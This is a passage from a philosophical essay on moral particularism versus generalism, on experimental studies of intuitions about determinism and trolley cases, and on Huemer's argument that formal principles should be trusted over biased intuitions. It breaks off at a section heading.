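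Berker explains one reason for the move. Even if reasons in general don't have to work the same way in every case, some particular reasons might, because of what they are. Perhaps the fact that an act involves torturing a baby for fun counts against it in every possible case. Dancy can accept this as long as our ability to judge other cases doesn't depend on it. Garrett Cullity, in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discusses a "weak" particularism on which some features vary in force and others never do.

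The distinction matters when a principle and a verdict about a case conflict. If there are no true principles, the principle is false and the only remaining question is whether the verdict is right. But if moral judgement merely doesn't need principles, the principle may still be true, in which case the verdict is false, however sensitive the person who reached it. A cautious particularist therefore can't dismiss a principle just because it is a principle.

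### Can a principle list its own conditions?

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge are generalists, who think that moral thought depends on principles. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that Dancy is right about the borrowed book, but deny that particularism follows. A review of their book *Principled Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists five versions of particularism, all of which they reject.

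An invented principle illustrates their point: having borrowed something is a reason to return it to the lender, provided that the lender was entitled to it. Borrowing is then a reason in some cases and not in others, as holists claim, yet the principle has no exceptions and specifies which cases are which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives their historical example, Kant, who believed in principles as firmly as almost any philosopher. On their reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

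Dancy answers that this confuses reasons with what he calls enabling conditions. The fact that you promised to do something is a reason to do it, but the fact that nobody forced you to promise is only an enabling condition, without which the promise would not be a reason. Adding the condition to the principle guarantees that there is a reason somewhere in the situation, but Dancy sees no need for a guarantee. He also thinks the list of conditions has no obvious end. A promise may fail to bind because someone extracted it by threats, because it was a promise to do something immoral, or for a reason nobody has thought of yet.

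The distinction between reasons and enabling conditions seems sound, but a principle can respect it by naming the reason and then the conditions under which it counts as one. It is harder to settle how many conditions the principle would have to list. Berker finds it difficult to think of more than three or four for any of Dancy's examples, which is a manageable number, but there may be others he hasn't thought of.

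Dancy's remaining objection is that, if holism is true, any principle that happened to hold would be a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good simply is being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that pleasure is good except when it is malicious, and Little Joe's case fits the principle. The exception in the book case also has a plausible explanation. Returning a book matters largely because it respects someone's claim to it, and a thief has no such claim. But then the fact of borrowing never mattered in itself, and what did matter may not vary. Some generalists extend this thought, holding that a few basic reasons never change while the reasons that derive from them do. One proposal is that the basic reasons come from the virtues, so that an act's being kind or honest always counts in its favour. Dancy's counterexample is wiping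 a torturer's brow, which is considerate but is not made any better by being considerate.

### Learning to use moral words

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith base their argument against particularism on language. The abstract of *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) begins with an example of how new facts change our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge that she did wrong. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and judge that she did right. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first judgement.

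People who have mastered the word "wrong" can apply it to acts they have never encountered, although they learned it from a limited number of examples. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this is possible only if wrong acts share some pattern that we can describe without using moral words. If wrong acts had nothing in common except being wrong, no set of examples could teach a learner to apply the word to new acts.

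Nearly everyone grants that two acts alike in every non-moral respect must be morally alike. This guarantees some true generalisations, but they might be only an enormous list of complete descriptions of acts. Both sides agree that such a list is not a moral principle, since it explains nothing and most of what it contains is irrelevant. So defenders of principles also need to claim that we could not learn from examples without a pattern.

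Dancy has an alternative account of what a competent person learns. Someone who understands "and" can follow "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "And what do you think you are doing?", although no single meaning covers all three. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty knows a range of differences it can make, and can recognise a new one. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, also defends the view that wrong acts need not share a natural feature, but he claims only that the argument against it is not compelling and that particularism remains a live option.

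The comparison with "and" makes it plausible that a competent speaker needs no single rule, but it doesn't explain how the speaker recognises a new use as correct. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can say that the uses still form a complicated pattern. There probably is some pattern, because successful learning would otherwise be hard to explain. But people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and moral patterns may be like that. A revisionist needs a stated principle to set against a verdict, so a pattern that nobody can state is of little use.

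### Principles that hold in normal conditions

Margaret Little and Mark Lance take a position between the two camps. They keep generalisations such as "lying is wrong", but understand them as claims about normal or privileged conditions. "Tigers have stripes" is true in much the same way, and a tiger without stripes doesn't refute it. Lying may be right when a murderer at the door asks where your friend is hiding. It may also lose its usual significance altogether, as in a game where deceiving the other players is part of the fun. The rule against lying has no point in such a game, so there is no wrongness to outweigh.

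These generalisations still explain things. If "lying is wrong" meant only that most lies are wrong, knowing that an act was a lie would not tell us why it was wrong. Little and Lance think that lying in normal conditions is wrong because it is lying, and that a departure from those conditions explains why a particular lie is not wrong. However, someone has to judge which conditions are normal. A defender of the verdict that famine relief is optional could say that Singer's principle holds for sudden emergencies but not when need never ends. We can't use the principle to decide whether that is right, but anyone who claims it has to explain why endless need would stop the principle from holding.

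### What a particularist does about a conflict

Singer in effect argues that if someone's need for help that is easy to give makes a decisive difference at the pond, it must make the same difference when the person is far away. Dancy would reject the "must". He allows us to infer only that a feature that mattered in one case might well matter in another, and that we had better check. So a particularist never lets a principle override a verdict merely because the principle is general.

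Looking closely at the case may still overturn the verdict. Dancy thinks that some features count a certain way by default, so that pain is bad unless something explains why it isn't. If a starving person's need works in the same way, the person who keeps her money has to find something that cancels or outweighs that need. The candidates will be the differences that Singer and Unger examined, and they look no stronger when considered one case at a time.

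Holism also limits what anyone can infer from comparing pairs of cases, a method Unger and Kamm both use. If a feature's force depends on the other features present, whether it makes a difference in one pair doesn't show what difference it makes in other cases.

The danger is special pleading, in which someone admits that an act would be wrong for others but makes an exception for himself. Dancy recognises this problem, which arises because one can always find some difference between one's own case and a case of plain duty. He says everyone agrees that two cases that deserve different verdicts must differ in some relevant way, but that philosophers disagree about whether the person judging must be able to say what the difference is. If nobody has to identify it, a biased verdict is almost impossible to correct. It seems reasonable to ask for at least a suggestion, which others can examine.

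In *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophical Methods*, Nye imagines the slaveholder using Dancy's vocabulary to claim that a slave's race disables the reason against harming him. Nye concedes that Dancy can still ask whether skin colour and ancestry should have that effect in this case. They plainly shouldn't. But it is hard to see how someone could understand why they don't matter here and still think they might matter for the next slave, so the answer is already close to a general principle.

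Makin resists principles for a different reason. If someone claims there is a raccoon in the house, we ask how she knows, and she points to paw prints. If she claims it would be wrong to tell Jones a certain story, we ask why, and she answers that it would hurt Jones's feelings. The paw prints are only evidence of the raccoon, whereas hurting Jones's feelings is what makes telling the story wrong. Makin therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat verdicts as data that confirm a principle and then use the principle to reject the verdicts that don't fit. He is right that we can often give the reason without citing a principle. But the slaveholder can also give a reason, and we still need some way to tell that it is a bad one.

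### Bizarre cases

Dancy described the virtuous person as having a "contentless ability" to see what matters when it matters. Other particularists compare moral judgement to a practical skill, which people acquire through experience and can't fully put into words. But a skill learned in some conditions doesn't always carry over to others. Years of driving on roads don't qualify anyone to drive on ice, and experience of promises, debts and quarrels may not qualify anyone to judge a case with four options and two trolleys.

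McKeever and Ridge argue against particularists that a wise person can judge reliably across a full range of new circumstances, and that she could do this only if a finite number of reasons and conditions worked in regular ways, which exceptionless principles could describe. Some of their critics answer that nobody is that wise. Uri Leibowitz, for example, treats moral wisdom as a skill that covers a great deal but can fail in utterly novel circumstances. This avoids the need for exceptionless principles, but it also means admitting that a verdict about a bizarre case has much less authority than one about a borrowed book. The person judging may not notice the difference, because she can feel just as certain about a case her skill doesn't cover.

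Principles that we learn only from ordinary cases have the same weakness. Newton's laws fit measurements at everyday speeds but fail near the speed of light. A moral principle that lists its own conditions includes only those that people have come across, and a strange case may contain another. Little and Lance's generalisations hold in normal conditions, which a bizarre case may not meet. Principles do have an advantage, because people can read them, ask why they should be true, and check whether the explanation still applies. The rule about borrowing extends easily to a book on a space station, because we know why theft cancels the lender's claim. Without such an explanation, a principle's success in ordinary life is little reason to trust it in a case unlike any that we have met.

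The same caution applies to some of Dancy's own evidence. Familiar cases, such as stolen books and forced promises, show that some features vary in force. But holism covers every feature that can be a reason, and Dancy needs stranger examples for the features that seem most constant. To show that causing pain isn't always a reason against an act, he imagines that every right action grieves Satan, and holds that this is no reason against acting rightly. Against Ross's view that a promise always counts for something, he imagines promising not to keep one's next three promises. If moral skill is unreliable in such cases, they are weak evidence that no feature always counts the same way. The claim that people can make everyday moral judgements without principles doesn't depend on these cases.

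## The footbridge and the determined murderer: experiments on abstract and concrete judgement

People sometimes answer a moral question differently when it is put in general terms than when it comes up in a story. Experiments can show that an answer depends on something that shouldn't matter, or that people misunderstood the question, but they can't directly show which answer is right. In the best-known experiments, participants judge whether we can blame someone whose decision was inevitable, and whether it is right to kill one person to save five.

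### Bill and the two universes

Determinism is the view that every event follows inevitably from earlier conditions and the laws of nature. Incompatibilists think nobody would be fully morally responsible for anything if determinism were true, while compatibilists think people still could be. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, asked undergraduates at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including decisions. Given the past, John has to decide to have French fries at lunch. Universe B is the same except that earlier events don't completely cause human decisions, so when Mary chooses fries, she could have chosen something else. Over 90% of the students thought our own universe is more like B.

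Nichols and Knobe then randomly assigned each student one of two questions. Some had to say whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and is attracted to his secretary. He decides he can be with her only by killing his wife and three children, so he sets up a device that burns down the house while he is away on business. Of these students, 72% said Bill was fully morally responsible for the killings.

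The two majority answers conflict, because if nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, Bill can't be. No student answered both questions, but random assignment probably made the groups similar. If so, at least 58% of the students would have contradicted themselves if asked each question separately.

Nichols and Knobe also tested a one-sentence version of the story, in which Bill stabs his family to death to be with his secretary, because the long version might have made students forget which universe he was in. Half of the students said that he could be fully responsible, still far more than the 14% who thought that anyone in Universe A could be. Nichols and Knobe then told a small group about the conflicting results, pointed out that the two answers couldn't both be right, and asked which one to keep. The group split about evenly between the general answer and the particular one.

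### Does emotion distort the verdict on Bill?

Nichols and Knobe tentatively favour the explanation that emotion distorts the verdict on Bill. On this account, most people have an unstated theory that determinism rules out responsibility, but their horror at the murders stops them applying it. Nichols and Knobe cite an experiment by Jennifer Lerner and colleagues in which some people watched a film clip of a bully beating up a teenager and others watched abstract figures. Those who saw the bully later held people more responsible for unrelated acts of negligence.

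The opposite view is that people normally judge responsibility through emotional reactions, so the story engages a real ability and the abstract question doesn't. People whose illnesses blunt their emotions sometimes answer moral questions bizarrely, which suggests that removing emotion doesn't simply make people impartial. On this view, asking people for a theory of responsibility is like asking them for the rules of syntax, which they may get wrong even though they speak grammatically.

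Another possibility is that the story matters because it is concrete, and that emotion has little to do with it. People may have a fast, unconscious mechanism for judging particular agents, which takes in only certain facts, such as whether the agent knew what he was doing.

Neither of these alternatives would prove that the verdict on Bill is correct. Nichols and Knobe point out that people may apply their own standards of probability correctly and still go wrong because the standards are faulty. The same could be true of responsibility. If the mechanism for judging agents can't process the fact that Bill lives in a deterministic universe, its verdict is no evidence about whether that fact matters.

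To separate emotion from concreteness, Nichols and Knobe compared two particular offenders, a man who stalks and rapes a stranger and a man who cheats on his taxes. Each had done this many times before. In Universe A, 64% of students said the rapist could be fully responsible, but only 23% said this of the tax cheat. In Universe B, the figures were 95% and 89%. Both stories are concrete, so the difference in Universe A seems to come from emotion.

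Cova reports in *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism* that other researchers had a lot of trouble reproducing this result, although the gap between the abstract question and the story about Bill appeared again in several countries. Feltz and Cova (2014), in *Moral responsibility and free will*, pooled the available experiments and concluded that emotional reactions have little effect on beliefs about free will. The difference between high-emotion and low-emotion stories was much too small to account for the gap.

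Cova and colleagues also gave such stories to patients with a form of frontotemporal dementia that weakens emotional responses. The patients mostly held the offender responsible, much as healthy people did. If emotion were producing the usual verdict, they should have been more willing to excuse him.

Earlier experiments by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues support the same conclusion. They described a supercomputer that predicts, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, that he will rob a bank at a particular time. Jeremy robs it as predicted, and 83% of participants called him blameworthy. Anger at a crime can't explain the responses to two other versions of the story. When Jeremy saved a child from a burning building, 88% called him praiseworthy, and when he went jogging, 79% said that he acted of his own free will.

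Emotion may still affect some people more than others. Feltz and Cokely (2019), in *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions*, pooled studies linking extraversion with compatibilist answers. The link was strongest for highly emotional acts such as murder. There is no obvious reason why extraverts would have better insight into determinism, so this counts slightly against the verdicts on murderers. However, the low-emotion group included abstract questions about free will, so concreteness rather than emotion might explain the stronger link.

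### Did people understand the abstract question?

The abstract answer may be the mistaken one. Nahmias and his colleague Dylan Murray think that many people confuse determinism with what they call bypassing, in which what a person believes and wants has no effect on what they do. Nearly everyone, including compatibilists, agrees that bypassing would remove responsibility. Bill's story makes this confusion less likely than the abstract question does, because it gives his motive for killing his family and so reminds readers that what he wants affects what he does.

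Their evidence includes an experiment about the inhabitants of an imaginary planet called Erta. Some participants read that earlier events completely cause the Ertans' thoughts, desires and plans, which completely cause their decisions. Of these participants, 77% said that Ertans deserve credit or blame for what they do. Others read the same story with brain processes in place of thoughts, desires and plans, and only 19% agreed. Both stories were deterministic, and the question was equally abstract because it was about Ertans in general, so the participants' answers depended on how the researchers described determinism.

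When Nahmias and Murray asked people directly whether wants and beliefs make a difference in a deterministic universe, their answers correlated with their judgements about responsibility. David Rose and Shaun Nichols replied that the influence could run the other way, with people first denying responsibility and then agreeing that wants have no effect. They found that this model fitted their own data better. Oddly, Gunnar Björnsson found that people who agreed that an agent's wants had no effect were slightly more likely to agree that earlier events work by changing what the agent believes and wants.

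Cova answers that people take "what he wants" to mean what he wants deep down. He tested this with a story about a neuroscientist who gets a neighbour to kill his aunt by taking over the neighbour's body, giving him an irresistible urge to kill, or offering him money. When the neighbour acted on the implanted urge, participants tended to agree that his wants had no effect, even though the urge moved him to act. They also tended to agree that the scientist had worked through the neighbour's beliefs and wants even when he had simply taken over the neighbour's body. Cova concludes that Björnsson's statement doesn't measure what he intended. That seems right, but the experiment also shows how ambiguous the statements about bypassing are, and Nahmias and Murray's evidence depends on those statements.

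The confusion probably explains at least part of the gap, since the two stories about the Ertans are hard to explain without it. This limits what the experiments can show about revisionism. Nye trusts a principle only after carefully clarifying what it claims, whereas the students in Utah gave their first reaction to a question that many of them may have misread. Someone who has distinguished determinism from bypassing and still thinks that determinism rules out responsibility has a much better reason to doubt the verdict on Bill.

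### Pushing a man and opening a trapdoor

In trolley cases, critics have usually distrusted the verdict about the case. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of turning the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man, though each act kills one person and saves five.

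In 2001, Joshua Greene, a psychologist who trained as a philosopher, and his colleagues published a study in which they scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas of both kinds. Dilemmas like the footbridge, where the harm is close and personal, produced more activity in areas that researchers associate with emotion. Greene proposed that an immediate emotional reaction leads people to judge against pushing, while something more like calculation favours saving the five. His group also reported that people who approved of personal harm took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome that reaction. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times in 2009 and traced the pattern to a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the harmful act.

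In 2009 Greene and colleagues varied how the man falls from the bridge. The agent pushes him by hand, pushes him with a pole, or uses a switch to open a trapdoor beneath him, standing either on the bridge or some way off. Greene gives the rates of approval in his book *Moral Tribes* (2013):

| How the man falls | Approve |
|---|---|
| Pushed by hand | 31% |
| Pushed with a pole | 33% |
| Trapdoor, agent on the bridge | 59% |
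| Trapdoor, agent at a distance | 63% |

Touching the man made almost no difference, and neither did distance. People's verdicts depended largely on what Greene calls personal force, meaning that the agent's own muscles produce the force that strikes the victim. But around four in ten people still disapproved of opening the trapdoor, so personal force does not fully explain their verdicts.

The same study found that personal force affected people's verdicts only when the agent used the victim as a means of stopping the trolley, and not when the agent knocked someone over while rushing to save the five. This gives Kamm some support, since she thinks that our verdicts reflect a real difference between using a person and harming them as a side effect. However, Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, note that some studies failed to find a difference between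 means and side effects, especially where there was no personal contact. If people were following a principle against using others, it is hard to see why they would apply it less strictly when the agent presses a button.

### The argument for discounting the verdict

Singer took up Greene's early results in "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005). For most of human history, people lived in small groups and could kill only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, or with a stick or stone. A strong aversion to such violence would have helped these groups to survive. Nobody could kill by throwing a switch, so we have no comparable aversion to it. Singer thinks this explains why we react differently to the two trolley cases but gives us no reason to treat them differently, because it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing existed a million years ago.

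So he would discount the verdict against pushing and keep the judgement that, other things being equal, five deaths are worse than one. He thinks this judgement doesn't come from the same kind of emotional reaction and may be something we grasp by reason. Greene argues similarly in "The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul" (2008). He suspects that philosophers who build theories of rights on verdicts like the footbridge one are finding reasons for an emotional reaction they already have.

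This is an undercutting defeater. It is more specific than the complaint that our moral views have causes, because it identifies a feature that affects the verdict and that few people would defend once they noticed it.

Emotion's influence on a verdict would not be enough to discredit it. In *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophical Methods*, Nye observes that emotion very likely contributes to the verdict that we must save the child in the pond, and helps to explain why we feel so differently about a letter from an aid organisation. If we discarded every verdict that emotion influenced, we would presumably drop the one about the pond and keep the verdict that we may ignore the letter, which is the reverse of what Singer wants. Nye thinks that emotions often help us notice things we would otherwise overlook, such as the fact that children will die if we keep our luxuries.

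Some of the evidence that emotions distort moral judgement has also weakened. Nye cites an experiment in which people judged others more harshly after exposure to bad smells and dirty desks. Researchers later pooled fifty experiments on disgust and moral judgement and found a very small effect, which disappeared once they allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

### Berker on the irrelevant factor

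Berker makes the best-known objection to Greene and Singer in "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009). He reconstructs their best argument roughly as follows. The verdict against pushing responds to how close and personal the harm is, which is morally irrelevant. The judgement in favour of saving the five doesn't respond to anything irrelevant, so we should discount the first and keep the second.

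Berker points out that the argument depends on the claim that a certain feature is irrelevant, not on the brain scans. We accept that claim because it seems true when we think about it. So Greene and Singer are using one intuition, about which features matter, against another, about the footbridge, rather than replacing intuition with science. Unger's argument about conspicuousness needed a moral premise for the same reason.

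Greene largely accepts this in "Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality" (2014), but he denies that it makes the science unimportant. If researchers showed that juries sentence black defendants more harshly than white ones for the same crime, we would need the moral premise that race is irrelevant before we could criticise the juries. Almost nobody would dispute that premise, and we would still have learned something we needed to know from the research. This is a good reply for the behavioural experiments, which add much more than the brain scans do. People who reject pushing the man rarely mention the use of muscle as a reason, and it would be difficult to discover by reflection alone that using a pole affects their judgements in the same way as using a hand, while using a trapdoor does not.

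Another of Berker's objections is harder to answer. A judgement can go wrong by ignoring a relevant feature as well as by responding to an irrelevant one. Someone who only counts deaths ignores personal force, but also ignores the fact that the agent is using the man as a tool. Utilitarians and defenders of rights disagree about whether that fact matters. So even if the experiments discredit one reason for objecting to the push, they don't show that counting deaths is enough.

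They also don't show which verdict to change. If personal force is irrelevant, we should judge the push and the trapdoor alike, but we could do that by approving of both or by condemning both. Someone who condemned both might then begin to doubt that turning the trolley is permissible in the switch case. Thomson changed her mind in 2008 and concluded that the bystander may not turn it. Nye makes the same general point about order effects, citing an experiment in which people's verdicts on a trolley case depended on which similar cases they had considered first. Turning the trolley can't be both permissible and impermissible, but the experiment doesn't show which it is. Nye thinks we need a defensible principle to decide.

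### Where principles come from

In a 2011 reply to Singer, Joakim Sandberg and Niklas Juth object that his own principles also rest on intuition. He needs a claim such as "everyone's good matters equally", and he has no proof of it. If an evolutionary or psychological explanation discredits a verdict about the footbridge case, it isn't clear why a similar explanation wouldn't also discredit the principle.

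One answer to the charge that Singer must reject all intuitions or none is that they don't all come from the same source. Nado, in *How To Think About Philosophical Methodology*, argues that philosophers use "intuition" for the products of many different mental processes, which probably differ in reliability. A judgement about whether an act is wrong may involve emotion in a way that a judgement about logic doesn't. Evidence that one kind of intuition is biased need not count against the others, so Singer can reject some and still rely on others. He still has to show that his principles come from a more reliable process than the verdicts he rejects, and the trolley experiments did not test that.

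Singer and his co-author Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek try to show it by appealing to evolution. Partiality to themselves and their relatives helped our ancestors pass on their genes. Equal concern for everyone would not have helped, so natural selection is unlikely to have given it to us directly. They suggest that we grasp the principle of impartiality through a general capacity for reason.

Nye denies that being an evolutionary by-product makes a judgement any safer. Our eyesight was useful to our ancestors because it detected what was there, so its usefulness doesn't make it suspect. A moral intuition is supposed to be suspect because we can explain why people have it without assuming that it is true. But we can explain a by-product in the same way, by describing how evolved minds responded to their surroundings. So if this kind of explanation discredits intuitions that are adaptations, it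 also discredits those that are by-products.

Singer's best reply is to compare impartiality with advanced mathematics. Natural selection didn't favour people for understanding calculus, yet we trust our grasp of it because it comes from abilities that we can check elsewhere. If moral principles came from the same abilities, they would deserve some of the same trust. However, this assumes that reason can detect moral truths, and opponents of Singer's principles could claim the same support for their own. That support would also come entirely from the principles' connection with reasoning, and not from their being a by-product of natural selection.

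Nye thinks an evolutionary explanation of a moral judgement should worry us when we don't yet know whether a defensible principle supports it. The explanation makes it less likely that we were responding to such a principle without being able to state it. If we then find a principle that supports the judgement, where the judgement came from no longer matters much. He gives the example of Christian teaching, which may explain why Western societies condemn infanticide. It probably also encouraged opposition to slavery, but few people would reconsider that opposition after learning this.

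### Cases outside our experience

Greene has a different argument for distrusting the footbridge verdict, and it doesn't require him to say which features are irrelevant. Fast, automatic judgements work well when evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared us for the problem. It would be a kind of miracle if they also worked well on problems nothing has prepared us for, so Greene recommends slower reasoning for those.

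Stephen Butterfill develops this argument in *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, lecture slides from his 2025–26 course. He compares moral intuitions with our intuitions about moving objects, which are reliable for horizontal motion and straight tubes but unreliable for vertical motion and curved tubes. Even expert adults' quick judgements about objects, minds and numbers still have limits of this kind. By analogy, moral intuition may be reliable about sharing food in a small group and unreliable about trolleys and climate change. Nobody knows exactly where the limits of moral intuition are, but philosophers are likely to go beyond them because they look for fine distinctions and extreme cases.

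This fits the worry that moral skill may not carry over to bizarre cases, but it doesn't automatically favour principles. Butterfill extends the conclusion to debatable principles that philosophers accept without inferring them from anything else, since he thinks these also come from fast processes. Nye could object that we accept a clarified principle only after slow reflection. But even then the principle must simply seem true, and nothing guarantees that this impression is reliable for a claim about every possible act. We can use slow reasoning to work out what a principle implies for the footbridge case without showing that the principle holds there.

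### How a single case can change a principle

In "A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision" (2015), Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel tested how verdicts about cases affect belief in principles. They began with a utilitarian principle that participants strongly endorsed, then presented a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority judged it wrong to maximise utility. Participants afterwards endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change lasted for several hours.

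So people do let a case count against a principle, even when they were quite confident in the principle at first. Defenders of reflective equilibrium expect people to reason this way, but that doesn't show that the participants were right to revise the principle. Nye would want to know whether the dilemma clarified the principle for them or merely conflicted with it. A change that lasts for hours also doesn't show that someone has settled on a new view. They might forget the dilemma, or later find a principle that handles it better.

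The result is also a problem for anyone who treats principles as an independent check on verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that even professional philosophers' endorsement of general principles depended on the order in which they had just judged particular cases. If an irrelevant feature distorts a verdict, and that verdict changes which principle a person endorses, the principle will contain the same mistake. Citing the principle in support of the verdict will then seem to add independent evidence, but it won't.

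The experiments therefore don't support a general rule that abstract judgements are more reliable than concrete ones. Confusion probably affects many people's abstract answers about determinism, and personal force affects verdicts about the footbridge for reasons that few would defend. A principle is most useful against a verdict when the people who hold it understand it and did not derive it from verdicts with the same fault. Huemer, who discusses a wider range of biases, thinks that formal principles are the most likely to escape them.

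## Two harms that together benefit everyone: the argument for formal principles

The transitivity of "better than" is a formal principle. It says that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Someone can accept this without thinking that anything is good. Even so, Huemer argues that formal principles could give us reason to abandon a central part of common-sense morality, the belief that we may not harm one person just to give someone else a somewhat larger benefit.

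In his example of this belief, a driver is taking two dying people to hospital and can get there in time only by running over a child playing in the street. Most people think the driver must not do it, even though it would kill one person and save two. They may allow exceptions, for instance if the driver had to reach a nuclear bomb in time to disarm it. So they accept a modest ban, on which some way of harming people is wrong even when it brings others a slightly greater benefit. Nearly all deontologists, who think an act can be wrong even if it has the best results, accept a ban like this, while consequentialists reject it because they judge acts only by their results.

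### Mary and the two dials

In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, Huemer (2009) imagines two prisoners, A and B, who are being unjustly tortured with electric current. Mary, who works at the prison, can't stop the torture, but she can turn two dials. Dial 1 increases A's pain and reduces B's by twice as much. Dial 2 increases B's pain and reduces A's by twice as much. Mary turns dial 1 and then immediately turns dial 2. In the table, a minus sign means more pain and a plus sign means less.

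| What Mary does | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns dial 1 | −1 | +2 |
| Turns dial 2 | +2 | −1 |
| Turns both | +1 | +1 |

If Mary turned only dial 1, she would torture A more severely to relieve B, without A's consent. Huemer also stipulates that B gets relief only if someone in A's machine receives the extra current, so Mary would be using A as a means. The modest ban seems to forbid this if it forbids anything. By the same reasoning, it forbids turning dial 2, even after she has turned dial 1, since B still has a right not to be tortured. But turning both dials leaves each prisoner in less pain and affects nobody else.

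A formal principle turns this into a contradiction. It holds that if it is wrong to do X, and wrong to do Y given that one does X, then it is wrong to do both. The ban makes each turn of a dial wrong, so by this principle it is wrong to turn both. But that seems absurd, because if a single dial had lowered both currents by one unit, Mary should obviously have turned it. Huemer concludes that the ban is false.

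Suppose Sam can defuse a bomb only by cutting a red wire and a blue wire at the same time, and cutting either one alone will set it off. It would be wrong to cut either wire alone but right to cut both. This doesn't refute the principle, because the principle includes the condition "given that one does X", and given that Sam is cutting the red wire, he ought to cut the blue one. Mary's case differs from Sam's if each turn of a dial is still a forbidden harm when she turns the other dial too.

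### Which intuitions bias affects most

Someone who believes in the ban could keep it and give up the formal principle. Huemer argues for the opposite in "Revisionary Intuitionism", which begins with the evidence sceptics use against moral intuition in general. The sceptics point to conflicts like the one over famine relief, and to three kinds of bias.

One is culture. Most people in the West find polygamy clearly wrong, but in an anthropological survey that Huemer cites, 1,045 societies practise it at least occasionally and only 186 are exclusively monogamous. Our view of it probably depends on where we grew up.

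Evolution is another. The belief that our own children matter more than other people's helps spread our genes whether or not it is true.

Personal interests and emotions also affect our judgements. Someone who decides that letting people die is as bad as killing them may feel obliged to give away a lot of money, which is a motive to avoid that conclusion. Courts keep a defendant's relatives off the jury without first proving that they would be unfair, and the sceptic thinks we should be as careful about our own moral judgements.

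Huemer accepts much of this evidence but denies that it counts equally against all intuitions. People feel much more strongly about "killing deformed infants is acceptable" than about "a being has a right to something only if it can desire that thing". Evolution could easily have shaped our attitudes to incest or to our children, but it is unlikely to have shaped our views on whether the value of two lives is the sum of their separate values, since our ancestors probably did little abstract reasoning. Cultures have detailed rules about whom one may marry and how to greet a stranger, but it is hard to say whether ours endorses Kant's categorical imperative. So these biases mostly affect moderately general principles, such as "adultery is wrong", and verdicts about cases.

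He seems right that abstract principles are less exposed to bias, but they aren't free of it. Western societies do teach some very general doctrines, such as the Golden Rule and the equality of all human beings. The claim that killing is worse than letting die is also quite general, and well-off people have a financial interest in believing it.

### Rules for screening intuitions

Huemer turns the sceptics' evidence into four rules:

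- Rely on a large body of intuitions that fit together, and don't put great weight on any single one.
- Avoid intuitions that few people share, that are specific to your own culture, or that favour your society's practices over those of others.
- Distrust intuitions that favour behaviour likely to promote reproduction, especially if they don't fit with other intuitions.
- Distrust intuitions that favour you over other people.

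Strength of feeling, which Huemer says philosophers usually go by, is not on the list.

Huemer thinks revision is most needed in sexual morality, where attitudes are emotional, vary between cultures and often have an obvious evolutionary explanation. He would reject most traditional prohibitions on what consenting adults do. He also approves of Singer's reply to the objection that Singer's own arguments for abortion would permit infanticide. Singer says that our horror at infanticide may come from an evolved instinct to protect babies, from their helpless and sometimes cute appearance, and from our particular culture, since Plato, Aristotle and Seneca accepted the killing of deformed infants. These explanations make the horror weaker evidence against an otherwise acceptable theory, but they don't show that infanticide is permissible.

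However, the rules can't be applied mechanically. The rule about culture counts against the conviction that slavery is wrong, because many societies have accepted slavery and the conviction favours our society over them. Huemer can reply that this conviction fits with many other intuitions, including that harm matters whatever the victim's race. This is a good reply, but it means an intuition can fail one of the rules and still be true, so we have to judge whether support from other intuitions makes up for the failure.

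The rules also don't settle the dispute about famine relief by themselves. They count against the verdict that giving is optional, because that verdict suits the people who would have to pay. But they may also count against the verdict about the pond, because an evolved instinct to protect children may contribute to it.

### Six witnesses and a licence plate

The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that reflection can't remove this kind of bias, because we assess each moral judgement using other moral judgements. If evolution has distorted most of them, we are only comparing mistakes with mistakes. She likens this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

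Huemer answers with the example of a detective who separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two say the getaway car's licence number was X78 41A, and the other four give four different numbers. At least four of the six are wrong, but the detective can still conclude that the number was probably X78 41A. If the witnesses had picked six-character numbers at random, the chance of any two agreeing would have been about one in 145 million. Similarly, if only a third of our moral intuitions were accurate, we might recognise the accurate ones because they fitted together, while the rest conflicted with them and with each other.

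This shows that reflection on mostly unreliable judgements can sometimes lead to the truth. But the detective's reasoning works only because the witnesses didn't confer and were more reliable than chance. Moral intuitions may not be independent of one another. Huemer himself says that each bias pushes intuitions in a particular direction. Errors with a common cause can agree, as the slaveholder's verdicts do, so the largest coherent set of intuitions might be the biased one.

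Huemer has a better answer. If we know which way a bias pushes, we can give less weight to the intuitions we would expect it to produce, just as a detective would discount two witnesses who turned out to be friends of the suspect. Evidence of bias is an undercutting defeater, so it need not come from other moral judgements, which at least partly breaks Street's circle. But removing suspicious intuitions does not prove that the rest are reliable. Like the detective, Huemer still has to assume that they do better than chance.

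### Two assassins, and the principles that survive

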